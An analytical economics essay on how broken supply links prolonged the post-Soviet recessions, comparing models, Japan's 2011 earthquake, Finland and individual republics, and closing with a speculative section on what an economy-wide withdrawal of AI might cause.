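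Trouble with one product can spread to everything that depends on it. In the version of Elliott and colleagues' model where products differ, the collapse of one also stops all the products that need it, directly or indirectly, even if their other supply links are strong.

They also explain why market economies may end up near a tipping point. When a firm decides how much to spend on making its supply links more reliable, it ignores the benefit to its customers, and to their customers in turn, so firms as a group may spend too little.

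This explanation fits the Soviet Union only in part. Factories spent heavily to secure supplies, but the state also forced suppliers to deliver. When that compulsion weakened, supply links could become less reliable even if factories tried as hard as before. Elliott and colleagues, drawing on Blanchard and Kremer's work, cite the former Soviet Union as a place that suffered a large shock of this kind.

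Firms may respond to unreliable suppliers by making simpler products. *Contagious disruptions and complexity traps in economic development* (Brummitt, Huremovic and colleagues, 2017) models producers who choose how many inputs their product needs and how many suppliers to approach. More complex products are worth more, but each additional supplier costs money. In one example, where suppliers deliver only half the time, the best choice is a product with one input and three possible suppliers. If suppliers are unreliable enough, producers stop depending on others at all, and the economy can remain stuck in that state.

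The shift in the former Soviet bloc from manufactured goods toward raw materials looks similar, though demand from abroad could also explain it.

### Which joint failures are worse than the sum

These theories show that losing substitutes can be disastrous, but not how often it happens in a real network. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, studied this with Ecuadorian tax records from 2015, which show sales between 86,385 firms. They simulated failures and calculated the

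amplification factor = loss when several firms fail together / sum of the losses when each fails alone

If either of two failures alone cuts output by 40 percent, but both together cut it by 100 percent, the factor is the joint loss divided by the sum of the separate losses, or 100/80 = 1.25. A factor of 1 means the losses add up, and a factor below 1 means they overlap.

In the simulations, the damage from a failed supplier depends partly on how much of its industry is still working. A supplier with 5 percent of its industry's sales is fairly easy to replace if its competitors are running. If firms with 90 percent of the sales have already stopped, that supplier makes up half of the remaining industry, and its customers have few other firms to buy from. Fialkowski and colleagues find that this loss of alternative suppliers causes the large amplification factors.

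The most extreme pair of firms would reduce national output by less than 0.4 percent if each failed separately. If both failed together, they would reduce it by 94 percent, an amplification factor of 257. The smaller firm supplies an essential input to a company whose failure would spread through most of the economy. The larger firm is in the same industry and could normally replace the smaller one as a supplier. The two need not trade with each other, so neither has an obvious reason to worry about the other.

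Firms in different industries can also do more damage by failing together than separately. In 17 of the 32 most damaging pairs that Fialkowski and colleagues examined, both failures disrupted the same industry further down the supply chain, which then had too few working firms to replace the ones that stopped.

Such cases are rare. In a random sample of two million pairs, only 2,836, or 0.14 percent, had an amplification factor above 4, and most pairs with amplified losses did little total damage. Amplification raised the average loss from two failures by only 0.71 percent. Most pairs are too far apart in the network to affect each other, so their losses add up. In other pairs, the losses overlap. For example, if a factory loses half its supply of two essential inputs, it can still make half as much as before, the same as if it had lost half of only one.

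The explanation for amplification is more convincing than the factor of 257, because the largest losses in the simulations are probably exaggerated. In the model, the failure of any one of 64 firms would reduce national production by more than 80 percent, which is hard to believe of an economy with tens of thousands of firms. The model leaves out imports, stocks of materials, price changes and the search for new suppliers, which can all reduce losses. Fialkowski and colleagues say their results are an upper limit if the disruption spreads slowly, perhaps over months.

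The average for random pairs is also of little use for estimating the effect of a shock with a common cause, such as a war, a trade ban or the breakup of a payment system. Such a shock can affect many producers of the same thing at once, and random sampling almost always misses those combinations.

### What happened after Japan's 2011 earthquake

Disasters show how far a disruption spreads when most of the economy still works. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off northeastern Japan caused a tsunami and the failure of the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. The four worst-affected prefectures produced 4.6 percent of Japan's output. Their growth rate fell by 2.2 percentage points from the year before, which would have lowered national growth by only about 0.1 points if the disruption had not spread beyond them.

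Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the damage using a credit agency's records of about 750,000 firms and their trading partners. They compared firms outside the four prefectures with similar firms at least five supply links away from the disaster area.

| Relation to firms in the disaster area | Reduction in sales growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct customers | 3.8 |
| Customers of those customers | 2.8 |
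| Direct suppliers | 3.1 |
| Suppliers of those suppliers | 2.1 |

Before the earthquake, these groups had grown at about the same rate as the comparison firms. Carvalho and colleagues found a similar pattern in western Japan, which has a largely separate electricity grid and had no significant power shortage, so power cuts alone do not explain the losses. The pattern almost disappeared when they replaced the real supply links with random ones.

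The figures for direct customers and suppliers may be somewhat too high because some companies with headquarters elsewhere had plants in the disaster area. When the comparison included only firms with one plant, the reduction was about 2.3 points for both groups.

Carvalho and colleagues then used a model to estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the loss. This is a different measure from the amplification factor in Ecuador, which compares joint failures with separate ones.

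Industrial production across Japan was down 13.4 percent in April 2011, but its growth rate was back to normal a year after the earthquake. In the four prefectures, production fell by more than 40 percent at first and was still about 3.5 percent below its earlier level a year later. Ports, railways and roads had largely returned to normal use within weeks. Most producers were outside the disaster area, and firms could still pay each other.

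How easily firms can replace an input depends partly on how much time they have. Economists measure this with an *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when inputs must be used in fixed proportions and rises as they become easier to replace. Carvalho and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 1.18 between different suppliers' goods over a year. They cite a study of the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies by Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, which found values of 0.20 to 0.62 over three months. The studies cover different firms, so time may not explain the whole gap, but Japanese firms could clearly adapt to some extent within a year.

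Japan's experience is good evidence that damage spreads through supply links, but it does not show what happens when the alternative suppliers are in trouble too.

### How far the Soviet network fits

Joint failures were dangerous in the Soviet network partly because suppliers that could have replaced each other depended on the same ministries, railways and state bank. Brown and colleagues found that Russia had more than one producer in most industries. A factory that lost its supplier in an otherwise normal year might therefore have found another, but in 1992 the other producers were often short of materials and cash as well.

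The hay-baler factory in Bishkek, for example, had two possible suppliers of its compressor part, but it had to pay both through the same failing payment system.

Many machines also had only one maker, which made single failures very damaging. But some of these losses must have overlapped, since a tractor plant with no engines lost no further output when its tire supplier stopped too. Joint failures in the Soviet network therefore probably did more damage in some cases, and less in others, than the same failures would have done separately. It is unknown which effect was larger.

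The reliability of supply links fell throughout the economy, as in the model by Elliott and colleagues. The share of enterprises that broke delivery contracts rose from 9 percent in 1989 to 24 percent in 1991. These figures do not measure how often individual links worked, because an enterprise that failed one customer may have delivered to all the others. They therefore do not show that the reliability of links fell from 91 to 76 percent, a drop that would take the economy past the tipping point in the table.

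None of these researchers fitted a model to Soviet data. Calculating an amplification factor for the Soviet collapse would require knowing how much output would have fallen if each link had broken alone, and no one has measured that. Even a disastrous collapse could have a factor below 1. If ten failures would each reduce output by 20 percent on their own, their separate losses add up to 200 percent, but together they cannot reduce output by more than 100 percent, so the factor could be no higher than 0.5.

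Soviet factories also had protections that the models mostly leave out, such as large stocks, their own workshops and barter.

Russian output fell for most of the 1990s, and many firms kept producing throughout, so the whole network does not seem to have collapsed suddenly. Particular industries could still have done so. If supply chains for tractors, trucks and medical equipment each reached a tipping point in a different year, total output would still fall gradually. But weak demand, tight credit and worn-out equipment could also cause a long decline, so the national figures cannot show how many industries collapsed suddenly.

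## Why recovery took so long, and where it came sooner

Ten of the fifteen former Soviet republics were growing again by 1996, but only Uzbekistan had regained its 1989 output by about 2001. Ukraine and Moldova were still below their 1989 output in the latest figures available for each.

### When each country recovered

The dates in the last column come from combining official figures for the fall since 1989 with World Bank growth figures for selected years, so most are ranges. The middle column uses 2021 because it was the last year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

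| Country | First year of growth after the low | GDP in 2021 as a percentage of 1991 | When GDP regained its 1989 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 1996 | 364 | About 2001 |
| Estonia | 1995 | No figure | About 2002 |
| Armenia | 1994 | 244 | 2001–06 |
| Azerbaijan | 1996 | 270 | 2001–06 |
| Belarus | 1996 | 206 | 2001–06 |
| Kazakhstan | 1996 | 252 | 2001–06 |
| Latvia | 1996 | 165 | 2001–06 |
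| Lithuania | 1995 | 173 | 2001–06 |
| Turkmenistan | 1998 | 368 | 2001–11 |
| Russia | 1999 | 135 | 2006–11 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1996 | 155 | 2006–11 |
| Tajikistan | 1997 | 190 | 2011–15 |
| Georgia | 1995 | 136 | After 2021 |
| Moldova | 2000 | 105 | Not by 2022 |
| Ukraine | 2000 | 69 | Not by 2023 |

Russia and Moldova had also grown briefly in 1997, before the financial crisis of 1998. FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Ukraine*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that Ukraine's GDP was 41 percent of its 1990 level in 1999 and peaked at 75 percent in 2008. By 2023, after Russia's invasion, it was down to 47 percent.

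The choice of starting year can make a recovery look much better than it was. Moldova's GDP in 2021 was 5 percent above its 1991 level, but in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Moldova*, output per head had already fallen by 16 percent between 1990 and 1991. Dabrowski (2023), in *Thirty years of economic transition in the former Soviet Union*, starts in 1992 because earlier data are lacking, and finds the fastest growth per head since then in Armenia and Georgia. Because both were close to the bottom of their collapse in 1992, much of that growth only restored lost output.

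According to the Gaidar Institute's *The Economies of the Former Socialist Bloc Countries Have Dramatically Changed*, Russia's GDP per head returned to its Soviet level in 2006. Total GDP probably took slightly longer to recover because the population had shrunk.

Deep falls in output take a long time to make up even when growth is good. At 4 percent a year, an economy recovers from an 11 percent loss in three years, but it needs almost 15 years to recover from a loss of 44 percent, the official figure for Russia. Once growth returned, it was usually faster than 4 percent a year. Russian output, for example, rose by 39 percent between 2001 and 2006. The length of the decline still needs explaining. By Dabrowski's count, it averaged 6.5 years in the CIS countries and 3.8 years in Central and Southeastern Europe and the Baltics.

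### Why firms could not restart alone

Suppose a steel mill needs coal from a mine, a pump factory needs steel from the mill, and the mine needs pumps from the factory. Each month, each firm uses one load from its supplier to make one load for its customer to use the next month.

If a strike closes only the pump factory for a month, the mine has no pumps the next month, and the mill has no coal the month after that. But the mill kept working during the strike, so the factory reopens with a spare load of steel to use when the mill has to stop. Each firm loses one month of production, and then all three are back to normal.

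Now suppose all three firms stop together and sell their stocks to pay wages. The mine needs pumps, the factory needs steel and the mill needs coal. All three could work if they had these inputs, but each needs another to restart first. If someone brings in one load of steel from outside, the factory can work in the first month, the mine in the second, the mill in the third and the factory again in the fourth. Each firm works only one month in three, and the ring needs three loads from outside before all of them can work every month.

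Cash can serve the same purpose as the outside load, because a firm with cash can buy steel abroad. Credit can too, but few firms in the former Soviet Union could get a bank loan.

No real economy is a closed ring, and former Soviet firms had some stocks and some foreign customers. Many kept working at a reduced rate, like three firms with one load between them. The example also leaves out lost demand, which can keep a firm closed no matter how many parts it has. But it shows why a firm could reorganize well and still not return to full production while its partners were in trouble.

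In the summer of 1994, Henley and Assaf visited large state firms in Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on a United Nations mission. *Restructuring Large Scale State Enterprises* (Henley and Assaf, 1997) describes a mining company that often had to stop work because it could not pay for energy and other inputs. Its customers were also short of money and often paid late. The workers had received no wages for two months, in a town that depended almost entirely on the mine and where winter temperatures fell to −40°C. But the mine would have declined in any case, because it had used up about 80 percent of its pit.

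### Lost machines and skilled workers

A factory director can strip an idle machine for a bearing the firm cannot buy, or sell the machine for scrap when there is no money for wages. Either choice makes sense if the firm may not survive the year, but both leave less equipment to restart when orders return.

An aluminum smelter that Henley and Assaf visited had a rated capacity of 55,000 tons a year. By 1994 only about a quarter of its smelting cells still worked, and it was producing around 10,000 tons. A lack of spare parts and investment was reducing its capacity, and it was close to becoming unprofitable to run. The same firm had closed a brass smelter because it could no longer get affordable scrap metal from the rest of the former Soviet Union.

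A modern aluminum smelter would have had to be larger than the old one to make money. It would have needed more electricity than the country could supply, so someone would also have had to build a power station and transmission lines. Western engineers often proposed ways to modernize metal plants in the region, but their proposals rarely included new foreign capital, and foreign partners expected to recover any investment within five years.

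Some of this equipment was not worth saving. The smelter used a Russian design from the 1940s and badly polluted the air and water. But a country that lets an old plant wear out before it can afford a new one loses that output until the new plant is running.

Investment fell even more than output across the former Soviet Union, according to UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute. Suppose 6 percent of a country's machines wear out each year and firms replace only a third of them. After eight years the country would have 28 percent fewer machines, so even fully repairing its supply links would not restore all its old output.

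Skilled workers left too. The mining company had 2,600 employees in 1991 and 1,700 in 1994. Most of those who left were skilled non-citizens, from other parts of the former Soviet Union or elsewhere. About three million Russians moved to Russia from the other republics after the breakup. Russia gained some of the skills its neighbors lost, but an engineer who has spent 20 years with the same ore mill knows things about it that are of little use anywhere else, and the mill may have nobody left who knows them.

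### Why new partners were slow to appear

New firms could have supplied some of the missing parts, but Harrison (2001), in *Are command economies unstable?*, argues that Russia lacked the enforceable contracts, secure property and trust between traders that such firms need. Soviet coercion had taken the place of these, he writes, and nothing replaced it when it ended. On this view, the lack of conditions for dealing safely with new suppliers was a bigger problem for Russia than the loss of particular old ones.

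Harrison concludes that Russia's economy went through a recession without being transformed. He supports this with a measure of how much employment growth differs between industries, which is high when some industries shrink quickly while others expand. It averaged 5.6 percent in Russia in 1991 and 1992, compared with 9.0 percent in Hungary and about 20 percent in Poland and the Czech Republic in the early 1990s.

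That conclusion is too strong, because the Russian figure rose to 10.0 percent in 1994 and 10.3 percent in 1997. *Economic Reforms and Productivity-Enhancing Reallocation in the Post-Soviet Transition* (Brown and Earle, 2004) also finds a good deal of change. Output, capital and jobs moved toward more productive firms, and less productive firms closed more often. Privatization seems to have helped, but there is less evidence that competition did. The paper's data are weak on small firms and startups, so they are poor evidence of how quickly new suppliers appeared.

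Officials often obstructed new businesses. Dabrowski describes vague laws that let officials harass private firms and extort money from them, which businesspeople call "state racketeering". Someone who wanted to open a workshop to make compressor parts would have had to deal with this before making any sales.

Existing firms had trouble finding new markets, partly because they still depended on links built for the old ones. Djankov and Freund find that places that had traded heavily with each other in Soviet times still did so in the mid-1990s, even after allowing for their size and the distance between them. They conclude that old infrastructure, production chains and business contacts slowed the move to new partners. They doubt that the pattern reflects lasting tastes or natural advantages, because planners had decided on the earlier trade. They may underestimate natural advantages, since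 planners still had to get cotton, for example, from places where it grows.

Old ties helped keep firms open, though a firm that kept selling to a poor customer in the next republic might put off looking for a better one.

### What rebuilt the links

Some firms organized to help each other through business associations. *Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?* finds that these associations reduced the initial fall in output. Russia's associations, many of them successors to the ministries, had staff who already knew who made what, but members still had to pay for any parts the staff found.

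Estonian firms changed partners quickly because they had little choice. *The collapse and reemergence of networks* (Davis, Patterson and Grazin, 1996) compared the supply networks of successful and unsuccessful Estonian firms before and after independence. Before independence, the successful firms dealt mainly with customers and suppliers in Estonia, and the unsuccessful ones mainly with the wider Soviet Union. Both groups then lost their links with the rest of the former Soviet Union, and afterward their networks did not differ significantly.

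Firms that had to find new partners did worse than firms that could keep their old ones, even after they had built similar networks. One explanation is the cost of replacing suppliers. Another is that firms with customers across the Soviet Union made things that few people in Estonia needed, such as large volumes of a single component.

Japan's experience after the 2011 earthquake suggests that firms can replace some of their lost suppliers within a year when most other factories are working. Former Soviet firms had to search among suppliers that were often in trouble themselves, so they probably needed longer.

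Foreign buyers with dollars could serve the same purpose as the outside load of steel. Azerbaijan attracted large foreign investments in new oil and gas projects, and its output more than doubled between 2001 and 2006. But oil production can grow without any old factory reopening, so an oil producer's GDP can recover long before its supply network does. For Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan, the dates in the table are probably too early to mark the recovery of manufacturing.

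Russia's lasting recovery began after the devaluation of 1998, which made Russian goods cheaper than imports and brought cash back into trade between firms. Oil prices then rose. Dabrowski attributes the region's rapid growth over the next decade to high commodity prices, a worldwide boom and the delayed benefits of the reforms of the 1990s.

Output in Ukraine and Moldova fell until 1999 and began to grow in 2000. Both countries import oil, so its higher price did not help them directly, but the recovery in Russia, a major customer, probably did. With the ring, one would expect production to spread from firms with cash to their suppliers, but an ordinary rise in demand would produce much the same pattern, and national figures cannot separate the two.

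### Narrower shocks: Finland, Poland and Albania

Finland lost its Soviet customers but kept its courts, currency and domestic suppliers. In the 1980s about a fifth of its exports went to the Soviet Union, many of them built to Soviet specifications. Gorodnichenko and colleagues cite a count of 133 products for which the Soviet Union bought more than 90 percent of Finland's exports. These products made up about 40 percent of Finland's sales there.

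Finnish firms redirected very little of this trade to the West. Shipyards that had specialized in icebreakers for the Soviet Union had to close their icebreaker facilities and switch to other ships, such as cruise liners. Specialized trade was therefore hard to replace quickly even in a rich market economy.

Finland's GDP fell by 11 percent between 1990 and 1993, and unemployment rose from 3.5 to 16.5 percent. To judge how much of this came from the loss of Soviet trade, Gorodnichenko and colleagues compare Finland with Sweden, which had a similar economy and its own banking and currency crises but hardly any trade with the Soviet Union. At the worst point, output was 21 percent below its earlier trend in Finland and 8 percent below in Sweden. The 13-point gap measures the trade shock only if the two countries' financial crises would have been equally severe without it.

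Gulan and colleagues estimate a smaller effect. Finnish exports to the Soviet Union fell from 2.4 percent of GDP to 0.8 percent in the winter of 1991. They find that this drop reduced GDP by 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points, three to four times the value of the lost exports, and explains 27 to 34 percent of the cumulative loss. Domestic shocks explain another 30 to 48 percent. The Finnish stock market crashed in the spring of 1989, more than a year before the Soviet trade ended, which supports their view that domestic shocks contributed. By either estimate, Finland lost a smaller share of its output from the end of Soviet trade than even Uzbekistan lost in the 1990s.

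Poland had a broader shock than Finland, because it lost Soviet trade and freed its prices within about a year. But it remained one country with one currency, and most firms stopped complaining of missing supplies within months. Gorodnichenko and colleagues apply their Finnish model to Poland and Hungary and find that the Soviet trade shock explains at least half of the contraction in both. That is well above Rodrik's estimate of a quarter to a third for Poland. If they are right, the change of economic system did less damage in Poland than most writers assume, and a similar change should not by itself have caused a collapse in Russia.

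Albania also changed its economic system, but it had few foreign supply links to lose, and its recession was comparatively mild. *How are the post-Soviet economies doing?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, puts Albania's GDP at 16 percent of the Western European level in 1990 and 28 percent in 2018. That is a success, but a country that starts so poor has more room to catch up, and growth over 28 years is weak evidence about the effect of supply links in the first few years.

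### Belarus and Uzbekistan

The governments of Belarus and Uzbekistan kept much more control over their economies than Russia's did, and their officially reported output fell less. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Are People Better Off Than They Were 10 Years Ago?*, GDP in 1999 was 95 percent of its old level in Uzbekistan and 81 percent in Belarus, compared with 58 percent in Russia.

One explanation is that state control kept old supply links working until firms could replace them. Belarus and Uzbekistan did hold on to their old markets. Djankov and Freund report that the share of exports going to other former republics fell between 1989 and 1996 in every country except Azerbaijan, Belarus and Uzbekistan. But Belarusian and Uzbek firms may also have had nothing they could sell elsewhere.

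Both countries had other advantages. Dabrowski points out that Belarus bought Russian oil and gas at a discount and sold refined oil products and fertilizer at world prices. Uzbekistan produced its own energy and could export cotton on good terms. He also cites a study that attributes Uzbekistan's mild decline partly to a low level of industrialization. His table casts doubt on this, because industry employed 29 percent of Uzbek workers in 1991 but only 16 percent in Kazakhstan and 10 percent in Georgia, where output fell much further. But these figures are modeled estimates, so they don't disprove the study's explanation.

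Officials in both countries may also have exaggerated output, and statisticians in Belarus sometimes understated inflation, which made real growth look higher. Johnson and colleagues' estimates, which use electricity consumption as a rough check, still show Uzbekistan with the smallest fall in output of the eight CIS countries covered, but they show a much larger fall in Belarus than in Russia. Uzbekistan's relatively small fall therefore looks real, but the evidence that Belarus did better than Russia in those years depends on official figures.

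The governments of Turkmenistan and Ukraine also kept most prices under control until 1994, yet output fell for eight years in Turkmenistan and ten in Ukraine, longer than in any other CIS country. Price controls were therefore not enough to prevent a long decline. Officials also had to be able to make suppliers deliver. The Uzbek government may have been able to do this while the Ukrainian government could not, but there is no direct evidence of it.

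*Post-Soviet Russian economic collapse* (2017), a commentary from the news agency Inter Press Service, attributes the long recessions to distorted industry, the collapse of state institutions and bad policy. It treats Uzbekistan, Belarus and Estonia as exceptions. Estonia freed its economy much faster than the other two, so the speed of reform cannot be what they had in common. The common feature may have been a government that could still collect taxes and enforce its rules. Turkmenistan is hard to fit into this account because its government kept tight control and output still fell by almost half.

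### War, institutions or the breadth of the breakup?

War is another possible explanation for the slow recovery. The averages below, calculated mostly from Dabrowski's figures for individual countries, compare the five CIS countries most affected by armed conflict with the other seven.

| Group | Average fall in output, percent | Average years of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Tajikistan | 63 | 5.8 |
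| The seven other CIS countries | 42 | 7.0 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 43 | 5.3 |
| Central and Southeastern Europe, including the Baltics | 23 | 3.8 |

War deepened the fall in output but apparently didn't prolong it. Armenia was fighting Azerbaijan in the early 1990s, yet it was the first of the fifteen former Soviet republics to grow again. This may be partly because war concentrates the losses in fewer years and leaves an economy so small that almost any improvement counts as growth. But war cannot explain why the economies of the more peaceful CIS countries shrank for the longest time.

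It also cannot explain why those seven countries and the Baltics lost almost twice as much output as the average for Central and Southeastern Europe. All ten lost their planners, their common currency and their open internal borders within about three years, which fits the argument that a broad disruption does more damage. They also started with more military industry and more distorted prices than Central Europe, which would have deepened the fall even if every supplier had kept delivering.

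Among the former republics, breadth explains much less. The Baltics and the seven CIS countries that were more peaceful went through the same breakup and lost about the same share of output, but the decline was almost two years shorter in the Baltics. The Baltic governments reformed faster, were close to rich markets and had the prospect of joining the European Union, which they joined in 2004. Even so, the Baltics had only a modest lead in regaining their 1989 output. Kazakhstan, with its oil, and Belarus, with its cheap Russian energy, also did so by 2006.

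Freeing prices and trade was not enough for a quick recovery either. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development scored countries each year on how far they had freed each. By 1995 Kyrgyzstan had the same scores as Estonia on both. Yet Kyrgyzstan lost half its output, while Estonia lost about a third, and Kyrgyzstan probably took at least five years longer to recover. Kyrgyz firms were far from rich markets and had to send goods through several countries that stopped, taxed or delayed them. Kyrgyzstan also scored lower on enterprise reform, which covers bankruptcy rules and how owners control managers.

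The effect of weak institutions on recovery is harder to test, because the collapse partly caused the weakness. A government that cannot tax idle factories cannot pay its judges and customs officers, who may then live on bribes, making it harder for the factories to reopen. The World Bank's governance scores for most CIS countries are at least a point below Estonia's on a five-point scale, but they are based on the opinions of experts and businesspeople. They also begin only in 1996, by which time industrial collapse and weak institutions could each have made the other worse.

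The breadth of the disruption probably explains much of why even Estonia needed about 13 years to regain its 1989 output. Institutions, policy and location better explain why Ukraine and Moldova needed so much longer. With only fifteen countries and so many overlapping causes, nobody can say with confidence how many years each cause added to the delay.

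## What the collapse suggests about withdrawing AI from a whole economy

Suppose most firms have reorganized their work around AI systems, which write their software, answer their customers, schedule their deliveries and choose many of their suppliers. Then researchers find that the systems are unsafe, or a war or cyberattack makes them unavailable, and within a few months every firm has to work without them.

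AI has never been withdrawn from a whole economy, and studies of AI dependence deal with much smaller interruptions, so any comparison with the Soviet collapse is an inference.

It is also hard to say how close today's economies are to that level of dependence. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers already used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, at work. But that figure doesn't show how many workplaces depend on them. An office whose staff use a chatbot to polish their emails can manage without it, unlike one that has replaced its staff with a chatbot.

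### Losing one provider

The hay-baler factory in Bishkek had only two possible sources for its compressor part. A firm that buys AI services can usually choose among several companies whose models do similar work, so it is less tied to any one of them. Changing providers still takes time if the firm has built its software, security checks and routines around a particular model.

The US government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic gives some idea of how long a withdrawal might take. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its Claude models. The same announcement allowed six months for the phase-out, according to Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). The military had already built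 Claude into many of its platforms, Fortune (2026) reported.

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). That period ended on September 2. More than three weeks later, an appeals court ruled that the Pentagon could continue removing Claude (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The removal may therefore have been unfinished, though lawsuits could have delayed it. Officials also chose the 180-day deadline, so it is only a rough guide to how long the change required.

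A more abrupt case came in June 2026. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* that the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to make sure it complied. Officials were worried that users could search software for security weaknesses by using a known way around the models' safeguards.

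This is the closest real case to a sudden withdrawal on safety grounds, but it affected only two models from one company. Anthropic argued that competing models had the same weakness. If so, its customers had substitutes, but a government that applied the same standard to every company would have had to withdraw those too.

### When the substitutes fail too

A second AI provider would protect against most ordinary outages if the two providers failed independently. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of AI service failures from January 2025 to October 2026. Disruptions to developers' services that lasted between one hour and one day totaled about 838 hours at Anthropic and about 887 hours at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each a little over 5 percent of the period. If these disruptions were unrelated, they would have overlapped for only about 47 hours, or 0.3 percent of the period.

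Some failures have a common source. AI providers gave no cause in 95 percent of their disruption reports, but among the disruptions with a stated cause, 27 percent began with the cloud companies that the providers rely on. On July 23, 2026, a maintenance error at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and other services for nearly seven hours, according to OpenAI (2026).

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of September 3, which Walker calls unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing center that also affected other companies using the center. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that public information did not establish whether the three failures had a common cause.

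If AI were withdrawn from the whole economy, every provider would become unavailable at once, so a contract with a second provider would give no protection. Firms in every industry would have to replace AI with people, and they would be competing to hire the same people in the same months. Former Soviet factories had a similar problem when they looked for new suppliers in 1992.

### What would stop and what would keep running

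In one respect, losing AI would be more like a power failure than the end of Soviet planning. AI is a single input from a small number of suppliers, and a firm that lost it would still have its buildings and customers. But as Summers's electricity example shows, losing an input that accounts for little spending can stop much of an economy if other production can't run without it.

The damage would depend on how firms use AI. Wu studied the operators of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public digital ledger. After an eight-hour AI disruption, programs that were already running traded as usual, but fewer operators released new ones. The number doing so was 33 percent below normal that day, 18 percent below the next day and 34 percent below the day after. On the fourth day it appeared to be above normal, though the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Over the four days, it was about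 15 percent below normal.

If AI only helps to write software, the software can keep working after AI is withdrawn, but a firm that needs a model to make each decision would stop at once. If people had found the models unsafe, firms might also have to inspect the software those models had written, which could take much longer than switching the models off.

Oh and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, to go without language models for four working days. Participants put off or gave up tasks, accepted lower standards, and found that work took longer than they expected. Some also understood their work better and felt it was more their own, and two found other people's help more useful than a model's. One said she would not have joined if she'd had a programming assignment that week.

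Ten volunteers are too few to show how common these reactions are, but their diaries point to a problem with using short outages as evidence. One participant postponed work until the study was over, and investors may do the same. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Cheng, Lin and Zhao found a marked drop in trading volume during ChatGPT outages. Short outages understate the damage from a long withdrawal because people can easily wait four days but cannot wait a year. In another way they overstate it, because a firm has no time to hire or retrain anyone before the service returns.

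An earlier withdrawal did little harm. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), they found no overall change in the productivity of experienced programmers, while less experienced ones produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was less than six months old, and few programmers could have reorganized their work around it by then. The larger effect Wu finds would fit growing dependence since then, though the two studies measure different people and different work.

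### Coordination, payments and courts

The Soviet breakup removed the officials who had matched suppliers with buyers. If a government ordered an AI withdrawal, both it and markets would still exist. But firms may by then have handed much of the matching to AI, so withdrawing it could cause a similar loss.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push firms to rely on AI, because a firm that insists on close human oversight of its investments and supply chains may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. After AI had handled a firm's purchasing for ten years, its manager might know as little about other suppliers as a Soviet director did in 1991. Withdrawing AI would then resemble both a power failure and the end of Gossnab, the Soviet supply committee. The manager would still have an important advantage over the Soviet director if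 the firm had kept readable records of its suppliers, prices and contracts.

Payments should work better than they did in 1992. The country would still have one currency and one central bank, and banks kept accounts on ordinary software long before they had language models. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists finance among the areas where disabling an AI system could cause serious disruption. If banks relied on AI to detect fraud or judge borrowers, losing it might lead them to delay payments or stop lending. They would also lose money on loans to AI companies. Finland's depression suggests that losses in one part of an economy can tighten credit in the rest, and firms without credit can't hire the people they need to replace AI.

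Courts would probably keep working too. In August 2026 a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). An appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September, but it was considering a different legal rule. The company therefore got two decisions on a national security dispute within about seven months. Former Soviet firms could rarely count on a court to enforce even a simple supply contract. A general withdrawal of AI would strain courts much more than the Anthropic dispute did, because thousands of firms might be unable to meet their contracts at the same time.

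### Would people still know how to do the work?

Lost skills could make an AI withdrawal worse than the Soviet collapse. When the hay-baler factory lost half its production, its workers still knew how to build balers and could have gone back to work if they had received the missing parts. A firm that has delegated its accounting or design to AI for many years may have nobody left who can do either.

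Experiments show that people can do worse without AI after using it only briefly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which some participants had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 57 percent of the last three problems and skipped 20 percent, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

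That gap is probably an overestimate, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass by using the assistant's answers. A second experiment tested participants beforehand to avoid this. The AI group solved 71 percent and the group without AI 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison may partly reflect differences between the people.

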